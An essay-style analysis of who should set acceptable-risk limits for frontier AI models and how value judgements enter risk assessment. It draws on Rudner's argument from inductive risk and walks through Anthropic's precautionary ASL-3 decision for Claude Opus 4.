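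A slow process is also less of a problem for setting a limit on harm than for setting a capability threshold. A limit of one extra catastrophe in 10,000 years does not become outdated when a company trains a better model. The capability that would breach the limit may change every few months, and a technical body could keep revising the threshold to match. But while risk estimates are poor, the limit could only guide the technical body.

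A different worry is that the public misjudges rare risks. Most people have no intuitive sense of the difference between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10 million, and a disaster in the news can make another one seem more likely than it is. This is a good reason not to ask the public how large a risk is, but a weaker reason not to ask how much risk they would accept. Someone can know the correct probability and still want extra protection against large disasters, as the second person in the example does.

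It is hard to tell whether public opposition to a risk reflects a mistake about the odds or a preference. If 70% of people opposed a model with a 1 in 10,000 risk of disaster, some might strongly dislike catastrophes, and others might have greatly overestimated the risk. Researchers could explain the odds with familiar comparisons and ask again. Anyone who still opposed the model would probably be expressing a preference.

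Governments also disagree about how much risk is acceptable. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey of limits across industries and countries, in which the acceptable yearly chance of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranges from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion. Britain accepts a chance of 1 in a million for transporting dangerous substances, while Switzerland rejects 1 in a billion for tunnels and fixed installations. A yearly chance of 1 in 10 million would meet the British limit but be 100 times the level Switzerland rejects. The different activities may explain part of the gap, but a committee of experts could not resolve the rest by measuring more carefully, and would have to choose how much risk to accept.

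For AI this disagreement has worse consequences. A Swiss tunnel endangers only people in Switzerland, but a model that one country permits can help an attacker in any other. A national legislature also represents only some of the people at risk, and none of those not yet born. If everyone at risk is entitled to a say, the level should come from an international agreement, which is much harder to reach than a national law. That difficulty is probably the most serious practical problem for the argument. An international committee of experts would be easier to set up, but it would not represent the people at risk any better.

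A published limit also gives companies a reason to produce low risk estimates, whoever sets the limit. But a company that sets its own limit can pass by either lowering the estimate or raising the limit. If someone else sets the limit, the company can only lower the estimate, and outside assessors can check that.

Accountable politicians can still make bad decisions, and those who want their country to lead in AI might accept more risk than a committee of engineers would. The argument is that the people who choose the limit should have some right to do so and that voters should be able to replace them if they choose badly, not that the limit will be safer. But replacing them would not reverse a catastrophe, so a technical body should be free to publish its objections and perhaps have the power to delay a release until politicians have responded.

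### What experts and the public prefer

Schuett and colleagues asked experts directly who should set thresholds, in a survey they carried out with the OECD in September and October 2024. They invited 379 people, mostly from the OECD's network of AI experts, and 166 took part. Participants rated each statement from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree), and between 126 and 128 of them responded to each of the following options:

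| Who should set thresholds? | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Panels that include governments, companies, academia, civil society and affected people | 1.08 |
| Governments and AI companies together | −0.03 |
| Governments alone | −0.42 |
| AI companies for now, but eventually governments | −1.03 |
| AI companies alone | −1.43 |

Of the 98 statements, the experts disagreed most strongly with leaving thresholds to companies alone. The statement that conflicts of interest can influence how thresholds are set averaged 1.54, among those they agreed with most. They also disliked letting companies decide until governments take over, although Koessler and colleagues, including Schuett and Anderljung, accept something similar as second best.

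The survey did not directly test the argument about technical bodies, because none of the five options was a standards committee or a testing institute. Another question about who should contribute to the decision gives only indirect evidence. Academic and research institutions averaged 1.43, civil society 1.28, intergovernmental organisations 1.19, AI companies 1.12, the people most affected 1.04 and the general public 0.66. The experts wanted broad participation, but rated companies slightly above the people most affected by the risks. Some warned that members of the public often lack the technical knowledge to contribute much. A quarter of the participants who gave their sector worked in academia, which may have helped academic institutions to come first.

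The experts had no favourite method for choosing a risk threshold. On average, they rated expert opinion, limits from other industries and cost-benefit analysis at about 0.6 each. They were neutral about inferring acceptable risk from everyday activities such as driving, which averaged −0.02.

The expert survey is limited because nearly half of the respondents who gave a location lived in the United States or Britain, and because its questions may have implied that thresholds are desirable. The researchers also ran an online consultation open to anyone, but only 45 people took part, and at least three of them had also answered the survey.

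Evidence about the wider public is scarce. The University of Queensland (2026) reports that 80% of Australians would support a ten-year delay in advanced AI to reduce the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 0.5%. A majority would support even a 50-year delay. The university concludes that AI poses far more risk than the public will tolerate, even if the chance of catastrophe by 2100 is only 2%, the lowest expert estimate it cites.

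These answers suggest that many people would give up a lot for safety, but not that they would accept a 0.5% risk. Someone could support the delay and still think the remaining risk much too high. If the 0.5% covers the years to 2100, it amounts to about 1 in 15,000 a year, which is nearly 70 times the loosest limit Koessler and colleagues cite for accidents that kill 1,000 people. An AI catastrophe could kill far more people than that.

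The answers may also depend on what people expect to lose. Ten years is a long time for a patient waiting for a treatment that AI might help discover. Australia has no leading AI developer, so other countries would bear much of the lost revenue, and Americans might answer differently. A survey would be more useful for setting a limit if it varied the risk, the number of deaths and the benefits separately. Researchers could then see whether people care only about expected deaths or also want extra protection against large disasters.

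### Ways to reach a decision

A regulator could consult the public and publish a limit. In the example, it would have to explain why it was prepared to lose the five lives a year or to risk the 10,000. Parliament could overrule it, and courts could check whether it had followed the law. This is the most direct way to make someone accountable and to bind companies to a rule. But a regulator that depends on companies for its information may come to share their view of what is reasonable, which is perhaps one reason the experts in the survey did not want governments to decide alone.

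Those experts preferred a panel with members from many groups. Whoever appoints such a panel has much of the power over the result, because it depends a great deal on who gets the seats. Suppose a panel of 15 has three members each from government, companies, academia, civil society and affected groups. If the company and academic members vote to release the model in the example and everyone else votes against, the proposal fails by nine votes to six. If academia had four more seats and those members also voted for release, it would pass by ten to nine.

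A panel with the final say would be hardly more accountable than a committee of experts, because nobody elected its members from universities or campaign groups either. It seems better suited to giving advice. Even then, people without money or status can find it hard to take part. Fraser and Bello y Villarino cite work on standards committees which found that civil society groups often lack funds, are ineligible for membership, have little influence once they join, or do not know how the process works. One proposed remedy is to pay people to participate and fund a central office to support them.

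A citizens' assembly would avoid some of these problems by choosing its members at random. Perhaps 100 people would spend several weekends hearing from both sides in the example, questioning the analysts and discussing what they had learned. They would have time to understand what a chance of 1 in 10,000 means, so their conclusions would reflect fewer simple mistakes than survey answers do. But a random group of 100 has a margin of error of about ten percentage points, so a vote of 55 to 45 would be weak evidence of which side most people would take. The reasons members gave would probably be more useful than the count. The organisers would also have to choose witnesses whom both sides trusted.

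A survey can reach thousands of people in many countries, which an assembly cannot easily do. It would show whether Americans, Indians and Australians differ in how much they fear large disasters. However, respondents spend only a few minutes on the question and never have to defend their answers.

Goodman suggests learning from cases in a "regulatory sandbox", where companies try out a system under a regulator's supervision and the participants gradually develop shared conventions. This suits a recruitment tool, because the company can correct mistakes that show up in the trial, but it suits catastrophic risks less well, because learning from a mistake could mean letting a catastrophe happen first.

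A government could combine several of these methods. It could use surveys to find out how widely people hold a view and an assembly to find out why. A regulator could then draft the limit, and the legislature could approve it. Technical bodies would estimate the risks and turn the limit into capability thresholds.

Before setting a number, the legislature could decide whether 10,000 deaths in one disaster are worse than 10,000 separate deaths, how much benefit society should give up for extra safeguards, and how sure a company must be that a risk is below the limit. If it decided only that deaths in a large disaster count for more, the experts in the example could no longer approve the model merely because its expected deaths were below five, but they would still need to know how much more those deaths count.

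Companies will release many models before any such process is complete. Koessler and colleagues accept that companies should define risk thresholds if regulators have not, and a company that does so can still ask other people what level of risk they would accept. In their assessment of safety frameworks, Stelling and colleagues look for evidence that a company has consulted the public or sought guidance from regulators on acceptable risk, and that it has justified any significant departure from the levels other industries accept. At least one company scored 0% on both. A company could do either before its next release without waiting for a law.

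## Whether risk assessment can be kept free of value judgements

If experts are to estimate a risk while accountable people decide whether to take it, the experts should be able to finish their part without making the decision themselves. Philosophers have argued since the 1950s about whether scientists can do this. It helps to keep three claims apart:

- Facts and values differ in kind.
- Different people should handle them.
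- Experts can complete a risk assessment without making any value judgements.

Someone can reject the claim about completing an assessment and still believe the other two. Suppose the hotel's engineer wants to know how often children drown in pools like this one. Several of her records say only that someone pulled a child out of the water, and she can't tell how many of those children would otherwise have drowned. She counts them all because she would rather the owner built an unnecessary fence than have a child die.

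Her choice of how cautious to be with doubtful entries is a value judgement, and it is now part of her estimate. But the real chance of a drowning doesn't depend on it. The owner still chooses the limit, and he could also have told her how cautious to be.

### The argument from inductive risk

Inductive risk is the risk of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis on uncertain evidence, where each kind of error has its own consequences. The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) that this risk makes value judgements part of science itself. Scientists accept and reject hypotheses as part of their work. Evidence never proves a hypothesis, so they have to decide when the evidence is strong enough, and that depends on how bad a mistake would be. They should require much stronger evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison than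 that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

Rudner also wondered how sure the Manhattan Project's scientists had wanted to be, before setting off the first atomic bomb, that it would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction. He wanted to know why they had thought that level of certainty was enough, and whether they had even asked how sure they needed to be.

Rudner's argument that science involves values applies even to a perfect scientist. He found earlier arguments for this view weak. They usually pointed out that scientists choose what to study or that they are biased like everyone else. Opponents could reply that scientists choose a topic before the science starts, and that bias is a fault they should correct.

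This also applies to a team testing an AI model. If the team concludes that the model has not reached a dangerous level of capability, it has accepted a hypothesis that may be wrong. The consequences of that mistake are very different from those of adding unnecessary safeguards.

Richard Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, agreed that accepting a hypothesis takes a value judgement, and concluded that scientists shouldn't accept hypotheses. Suppose a scientist tests a batch of polio vaccine for live virus. A doctor wants to give it to children and a vet wants to give it to pet monkeys. The same evidence might be good enough for the monkeys but not for the children, so a single verdict, even one based on the strictest standard, would be wrong for one of them. Jeffrey thought the scientist should instead report the probability that the vaccine is safe and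 let the doctor and the vet each decide.

In the same way, an AI testing team could report a 5% chance that a model has reached a dangerous level, and a board or a regulator could decide what to do about it.

### The probability at which to act

The decision can follow a simple rule, which comes from the standard method that Jeffrey used: choose the action with the best expected result.

Let *p* be the probability that the model has reached the level. Let *C* be the cost of needless safeguards, such as extra computing and blocked research. Let *L* be the loss from missing a real danger, after subtracting what the safeguards would have cost. (In the earlier formula for capability thresholds, *L* stood for a limit on added risk.)

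If the company adds safeguards, they are needless with probability 1 − *p*, so the expected cost of a mistake is (1 − *p*)*C*. If it doesn't, the expected cost is *pL*. It should therefore treat the level as reached when

*pL* > (1 − *p*)*C*

which is the same as

*p* > *C* / (*C* + *L*)

If *C* = 1 and *L* = 99, the cut-off is 1%. If *C* = 1 and *L* = 9, it is 10%. Suppose two people agree, on the same evidence, that there is a 5% chance the model has reached the level. The one who thinks a missed danger is 99 times as bad as needless safeguards will want the safeguards, and the one who thinks it is nine times as bad won't.

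The right cut-off depends only on how bad one mistake is relative to the other. Asking whether a model has "more likely than not" reached a level sets the cut-off at 50%, which makes sense only if wrongly deciding that it has is as bad as wrongly deciding that it hasn't. Hardly anyone would say that an overcautious filter is as bad as a biological weapon.

If a team uses a 10% cut-off and reports only that a model has not reached the level, a regulator who would have acted at 1% cannot tell whether the team's figure was 9% or 0.01%.

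### Whether reporting probabilities is enough

Rudner had anticipated Jeffrey's reply. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 5% has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 5%, which could also be wrong. Jeffrey answered that scientists needn't accept that hypothesis either. But he acknowledged that his view needed a satisfactory theory of how evidence supports a hypothesis, which nobody had, and that it described real science poorly, since laws appear in physics textbooks without probabilities.

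Rudner's objection also has a more practical form. Heather Douglas recounts in *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science* that philosophers had earlier tried to protect science by keeping values out of the step where scientists justify their conclusions. Douglas argued in 2000 that scientists face inductive risk well before they reach a conclusion. In one of her examples, pathologists examined the same liver slides from rats fed dioxin and disagreed about which showed tumours. Counting the borderline cases tends to overstate the danger, and leaving them out tends to understate it. A probability calculated from the counts depends on that choice, and its readers may not know that anyone made one.

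In a 2009 book, Douglas argued that values may influence how much evidence a scientist demands but may not stand in for evidence. By this standard, a company may demand strong proof before it adds expensive safeguards, but it may not lower its estimate of the danger because the safeguards are expensive. This keeps facts and values distinct even though both go into the assessment.

Katie Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, argues that Rudner's conclusion that scientists make value judgements holds for those who advise policymakers, even if critics were right about his original argument. This is partly because of the form their advice must take. An AI tester may have a vague sense that a danger is unlikely but worrying. If the company's report offers only "below High" and "High", the tester has to choose one, and the choice depends on which mistake seems worse.

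Gregor Betz's *In defence of the value free ideal* argues that scientists can avoid value judgements by stating their uncertainty carefully, as the UN's climate panel does. If an estimate of 5% depends on a doubtful assumption, they can instead report a range, or say only that the evidence doesn't rule out the danger. Betz thinks that with enough hedging, a claim is so unlikely to be wrong that the consequences of error hardly matter.

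Reporting risk as a range works better than critics sometimes allow, but the range may be too wide to guide a decision. Suppose the testers can defend a range of 0.1% to 40% and nothing narrower. Their report is honest and nearly free of value judgements, but it doesn't show whether the risk is above or below a cut-off of 1% or 10%. A narrower range would be more useful but more likely to be wrong, and deciding how much risk of error to accept again requires a value judgement about the stakes.

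The audience also matters. Stephen John's *Inductive risk and the contexts of communication* holds that the argument concerns what scientists owe the people they are addressing, and that it does not apply when they address the general public. Jeffrey's vaccine example suggests a possible reason, since a public statement reaches both doctors and vets and the scientist can't tailor it to either group. A team writing for its own board knows which decision the board faces, but its published report will also reach regulators, rival companies and people who dismiss AI risk.

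Rivkah Hatchwell's *Individual values and inductive risk* renews the defence of Jeffrey's reply, and argues that letting values into science through inductive risk conflicts with principles of scientific ethics. Aiming at value-free science may still be worthwhile even if scientists can't fully reach it. A tester who tries to report a probability will probably reveal more than one who reports only "safe" or "unsafe".

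### The Claude Opus 4 decision

Anthropic faced a decision of this kind in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 with its ASL-3 protections, which were for models that could significantly help novices with biological and similar weapons. The company had not concluded that Opus 4 could do this. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that Anthropic could not rule it out and acted as a precaution.

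Part of the evidence came from a trial in which groups of 8 to 10 people spent up to two days writing a plan to acquire a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources. Others could also use a Claude model with its safeguards removed. Deloitte, a consulting firm, graded the plans. Anthropic published these results in the models' system card, along with those for Claude Sonnet 4, a smaller model it released at the same time:

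| Group | Average score | Score relative to the internet-only group |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 25% ± 13% | 1 |
| With Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% ± 11% | 1.70 times |
| With Claude Opus 4 | 63% ± 13% | 2.53 times |

In its analysis, Anthropic set the threshold for "significant additional risk" at 5 times the score achieved with internet access alone, and judged that scores up to 2.8 times as high would keep risk "at acceptable levels". Every participant also made critical errors.

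Opus 4 scored 2.53, below the threshold of 2.8, so it appeared to pass. Anthropic nevertheless considered the result too close to the threshold to rule out the danger. It kept its ordinary protections for Sonnet 4.

A rough calculation supports that caution. It assumes that each group had nine people and that the ± figures are standard deviations of individual scores. The 95% range for the uplift from Opus 4 is then about 1.8 to 3.9, which includes 2.8 but not 5. If every value was equally plausible beforehand, the chance that the true uplift exceeds 2.8 is about 30% for Opus 4 and about 1% for Sonnet 4.

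If we treat 2.8 as the level that matters, the rule requires safeguards at a 30% probability whenever missing a danger is more than about 2.3 times as bad as adding needless safeguards. People with very different values could therefore agree about Opus 4. Sonnet 4 is a harder case for anyone with a 1% cut-off, though it easily passes at 10%.

If the ± figures are instead standard errors, which describe the uncertainty in each average, the chances become roughly 43% and 23%, and Sonnet 4 fails at 10% as well. The verdict could therefore reverse depending on what the ± figures represent, which is a purely factual question.

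Anthropic had other evidence about both models, and the trial measured only written plans. But the calculation shows why a result below the threshold was not conclusive.

Setting the threshold requires both facts and value judgements. In the earlier worked example, terrorists succeeded 0.01 times a year without AI. If a model really made them 2.8 times as likely to succeed, it would add 0.018 successes a year, or about one every 56 years. With a hundredth as many attempts, it would add about one every 5,600 years. Judging whether 2.8 is acceptable therefore requires an estimate of the number of attackers and a view on how many extra catastrophes to accept. The system card gives neither, and presents the figure as the result of a threat analysis.

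In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, an article for the research group Epoch AI, Anson Ho and Arden Berg (2025) could not tell where the cut-offs came from either. They point out that 5 times the internet-only score would be 125%, which makes sense only if scores can exceed 100%. Anthropic gave an alternative trigger, a "raw uplift" of at least 0.8. If that means a score of 80%, a group could reach it with only 3.2 times the internet-only score.

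Anthropic acknowledged some of its caution. It said that a written exercise is a much weaker proxy for a real attack, which also takes materials, persistence and practical skill, but that it used a similar cut-off to be conservative.

The consequences of each mistake also influenced the decision. Anthropic expected its new filters to block some legitimate requests and use moderately more computing power, and it could remove them later if the model turned out to be below the threshold. It also wanted practice with the protections before it needed them. That made *C* small, or even negative for a while, so a fairly low probability that the model had crossed the threshold was enough to justify the protections. Withdrawing the model would have made *C* much larger, and the same evidence might not have justified it.

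Ho and Berg, writing from outside Anthropic, reached a similar view. They did not think existing tests gave strong evidence that AI could enable amateurs to make biological weapons, but they still thought Anthropic was "largely justified" in activating the protections because the tests could not rule out the danger.

A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* asked how a model that has reached ASL-3 differs from one that a company treats as if it had. Under Jeffrey's distinction, reaching the level is a fact about the model, while treating it that way is a decision, which a company can sensibly make without being sure of the fact. OpenAI did much the same in August 2026, when it strengthened its controls on Astra before designating the model as Critical.

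### Value judgements elsewhere in the tests

Testers and their managers make many smaller choices before anyone reaches a verdict, starting with which harms to test for. Ziosi and colleagues note that the planning stage determines which impacts get most attention and how an organisation measures success. In 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from its list of harms, along with the graded scale it had used for that danger. Future of Being Human's *Orphan risks at the frontier of artificial intelligence* reports that much of the same danger returned in May 2026 as "harmful manipulation", in the document OpenAI wrote to comply with new laws. Regulators had begun to influence which harms were listed, and there was little evidence that manipulation had suddenly become more likely.

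The essay finds that risks tend to stay on companies' lists if they are severe, easy to measure and easy to audit, and if managing them doesn't put the company at too great a competitive disadvantage. Measurability is a poor reason to care about a harm, though it may be a good reason to work on it first. Newman and colleagues propose a longer list, recommending thresholds for eight kinds of risk, including discrimination and socioeconomic disruption.

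A defender of value-free assessment could accept all this, just as Rudner's opponents accepted that scientists choose their topics. Someone accountable could pick the harms, and experts could then measure them. But measuring some harms requires further choices. Orwat and colleagues explain that to measure discrimination, someone has to choose a concept of fairness and then find a metric for it.

A company also decides how much effort to put into assessing each part of a harm it has chosen to cover. In 2025 Anthropic gave priority to biology, so it ran no tests of its own for chemical weapons risks and relied on analysis by the British and American government institutes. That may have been a good use of its staff, but the choice reflects a view about which deaths are most worth preventing.

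Testers then have to decide how hard to try to draw out a model's abilities. They can remove its safeguards, give it tools, rewrite the prompts after each failure and keep going for weeks. If they stop too early, they may miss an ability that an attacker will find, but they can always do more, so when to stop depends on how bad it would be to miss something. Testing only versions without safeguards can also mislead them. On one of Anthropic's virology tasks, the versions of the models with safeguards scored higher than those without.

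Companies differ widely in how thoroughly they test their models, and a model that is tested little will seldom appear dangerous. *Human uplift trials* (Future of Life Institute, 2025) compares seven companies and lists a trial only for Anthropic, though Ho and Berg mention one for Meta's Llama 3. They also found ten kinds of biological evaluation for Anthropic's Opus 4, four for OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, and no published sign of any at four other developers.

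A model's score can depend heavily on how testers count its attempts. On a set of creative biology questions, Opus 4 averaged 0.45, but counting only its best answer from 30 attempts at each question raised its score to 0.81. Anthropic used the average, reasoning that an attacker could not tell which of the 30 answers was right. That factual argument is sensible, but it is less convincing if the attacker has some expertise or can test the answers. Someone very worried about such attackers would want to see the higher figure too.

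Pass marks raise the same issue. Anthropic set one test's mark at the average score of expert virologists, 22.1%, and all the models it compared had passed, including one it had released with its ordinary protections. On another test, a model had to match or beat experts on more than 80% of 33 questions. Opus 4 did so on 17, or 52%, and failed. Had that mark been 50%, Opus 4 would have counted as "expert" on both tests. Researchers can study what virologists know, but that won't determine how much of it a novice should be able to get from a chatbot.

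Experts often disagree, so someone has to choose how to combine their estimates. Suppose four experts each give a 0.5% chance that a model has reached a dangerous level and a fifth gives 20%. The average is 4.4% and the median is 0.5%. With a cut-off of 1%, safeguards would be required only if the company used the average. If the experts had made many similar forecasts before, researchers could check which method had been more accurate. There is no such record for AI-assisted pandemics, so the choice depends partly on whether it seems worse to ignore a pessimist who is right or to let one who is wrong decide the matter.

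Most experts Anthropic surveyed thought practical laboratory skill was important, but some thought people overstated how much of a barrier it is. The more this skill matters, the less a good written plan helps an attacker.

Finally, someone has to bear the burden of proof. Anthropic uses "rule-out" tests to show that a model is below a threshold and "rule-in" tests, with higher pass marks, to show that it has crossed one. On two long virology tasks, a score below 50% ruled the danger out, a score above 80% ruled it in, and anything in between called for more evaluation. Opus 4's best scores over five attempts were 83% and 72%. Sonnet 4's were 55% and 63.5%, so neither task ruled the danger out.

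Anthropic said Sonnet 4 "remains below our rule-in threshold". That was true, but this standard is more lenient than the one that decided the matter for Opus 4, where being unable to rule out the danger was enough. Other evidence favoured Sonnet 4, including its lower uplift and Deloitte's judgement that it was clearly less capable than Opus 4, so the decision may well have been right. But a company can often determine the result by choosing whether danger or safety has to be proven.

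### Making the judgements visible

Rudner wanted scientists to be precise about the value judgements they make and the alternatives they could have chosen. For AI, the simplest first step is to publish ranges. Anthropic could have reported that the uplift from Opus 4 was probably between 1.8 and 3.9, along with the assumptions behind that range. A range leaves more of the decision to the decision-maker. But testers still choose which assumptions to vary and how wide a range to give, and they can't publish everything. Anthropic withholds some results because they could help attackers, although it shares its full assessment with outside testing partners.

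A report can also show the verdict under several levels of acceptance. Suppose testers think the chance that a model has reached a dangerous level is between 2% and 20%, with a best guess of 5%:

| How much worse a missed danger is than needless safeguards | Cut-off | If the chance is 2% | If the chance is 5% | If the chance is 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99 times | 1% | Safeguards | Safeguards | Safeguards |
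| 9 times | 10% | No safeguards | No safeguards | Safeguards |
| Equally bad | 50% | No safeguards | No safeguards | No safeguards |

Only someone in the middle row would benefit from further research to improve the estimate. Readers can also see whether they disagree about the evidence or about the stakes. Experts therefore have almost no part in choosing the acceptance level, though the figures of 2%, 5% and 20% still depend on choices they made.

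Those earlier choices are easier to control if the decision-maker decides how serious each kind of error is before testing starts. Suppose a regulator sets the ratio at 9 to 1, and a company wants to show that the uplift from a model like Opus 4 is below 2.8. If the average scores and the spread stayed the same as in Anthropic's trial, again reading the ± figures as standard deviations, the company would need about 50 people in each group to reduce the chance of a higher uplift to 10%. If the regulator set the ratio at 99 to 1, the company would need about 165 people in each group to reduce that chance to 1%. The value judgement still affects the design of the experiment, but the regulator makes it instead of the testers.

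Fixing the ratio in advance also stops a company from picking one that suits a finished model. A fixed ratio won't settle every judgement, because testers make hundreds of small decisions and can't ask the regulator about each one. They could follow a general instruction, such as counting borderline answers as dangerous, and list the cases where it changed the result. But if every decision is cautious, the errors add up and the final estimate may be far too high. It would usually be better to make the best estimate at each step and allow for caution only when setting the cut-off.

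Testers sometimes find that they have asked the wrong question. The Opus 4 trial tested whether novices could write better plans. They could, but everyone still made critical errors. Regulators might then care less about plans and more about whether a novice could do the laboratory work. Ho and Berg suggest that companies could run laboratory studies regularly, perhaps every six months. They warn that a study that provides a working laboratory may exaggerate the help an attacker would get from AI, while a short study may miss what a determined group could do in a year. Testers know about such flaws, and decision-makers know which uncertainty is holding up their decision, so it makes sense for them to revise the question together.

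*Understanding Risk* takes this approach, which gives up more of the separation than the other remedies do because decision-makers influence what the experts study and experts influence what the decision-makers worry about. A company keen to release a model could keep changing the question until it got a convenient answer. To guard against this, the two groups could publish the original question, its result, and each revision with the reason for it. The experts would still have to report results that the decision-makers disliked, and the decision-makers would remain accountable for the level of risk they accepted.
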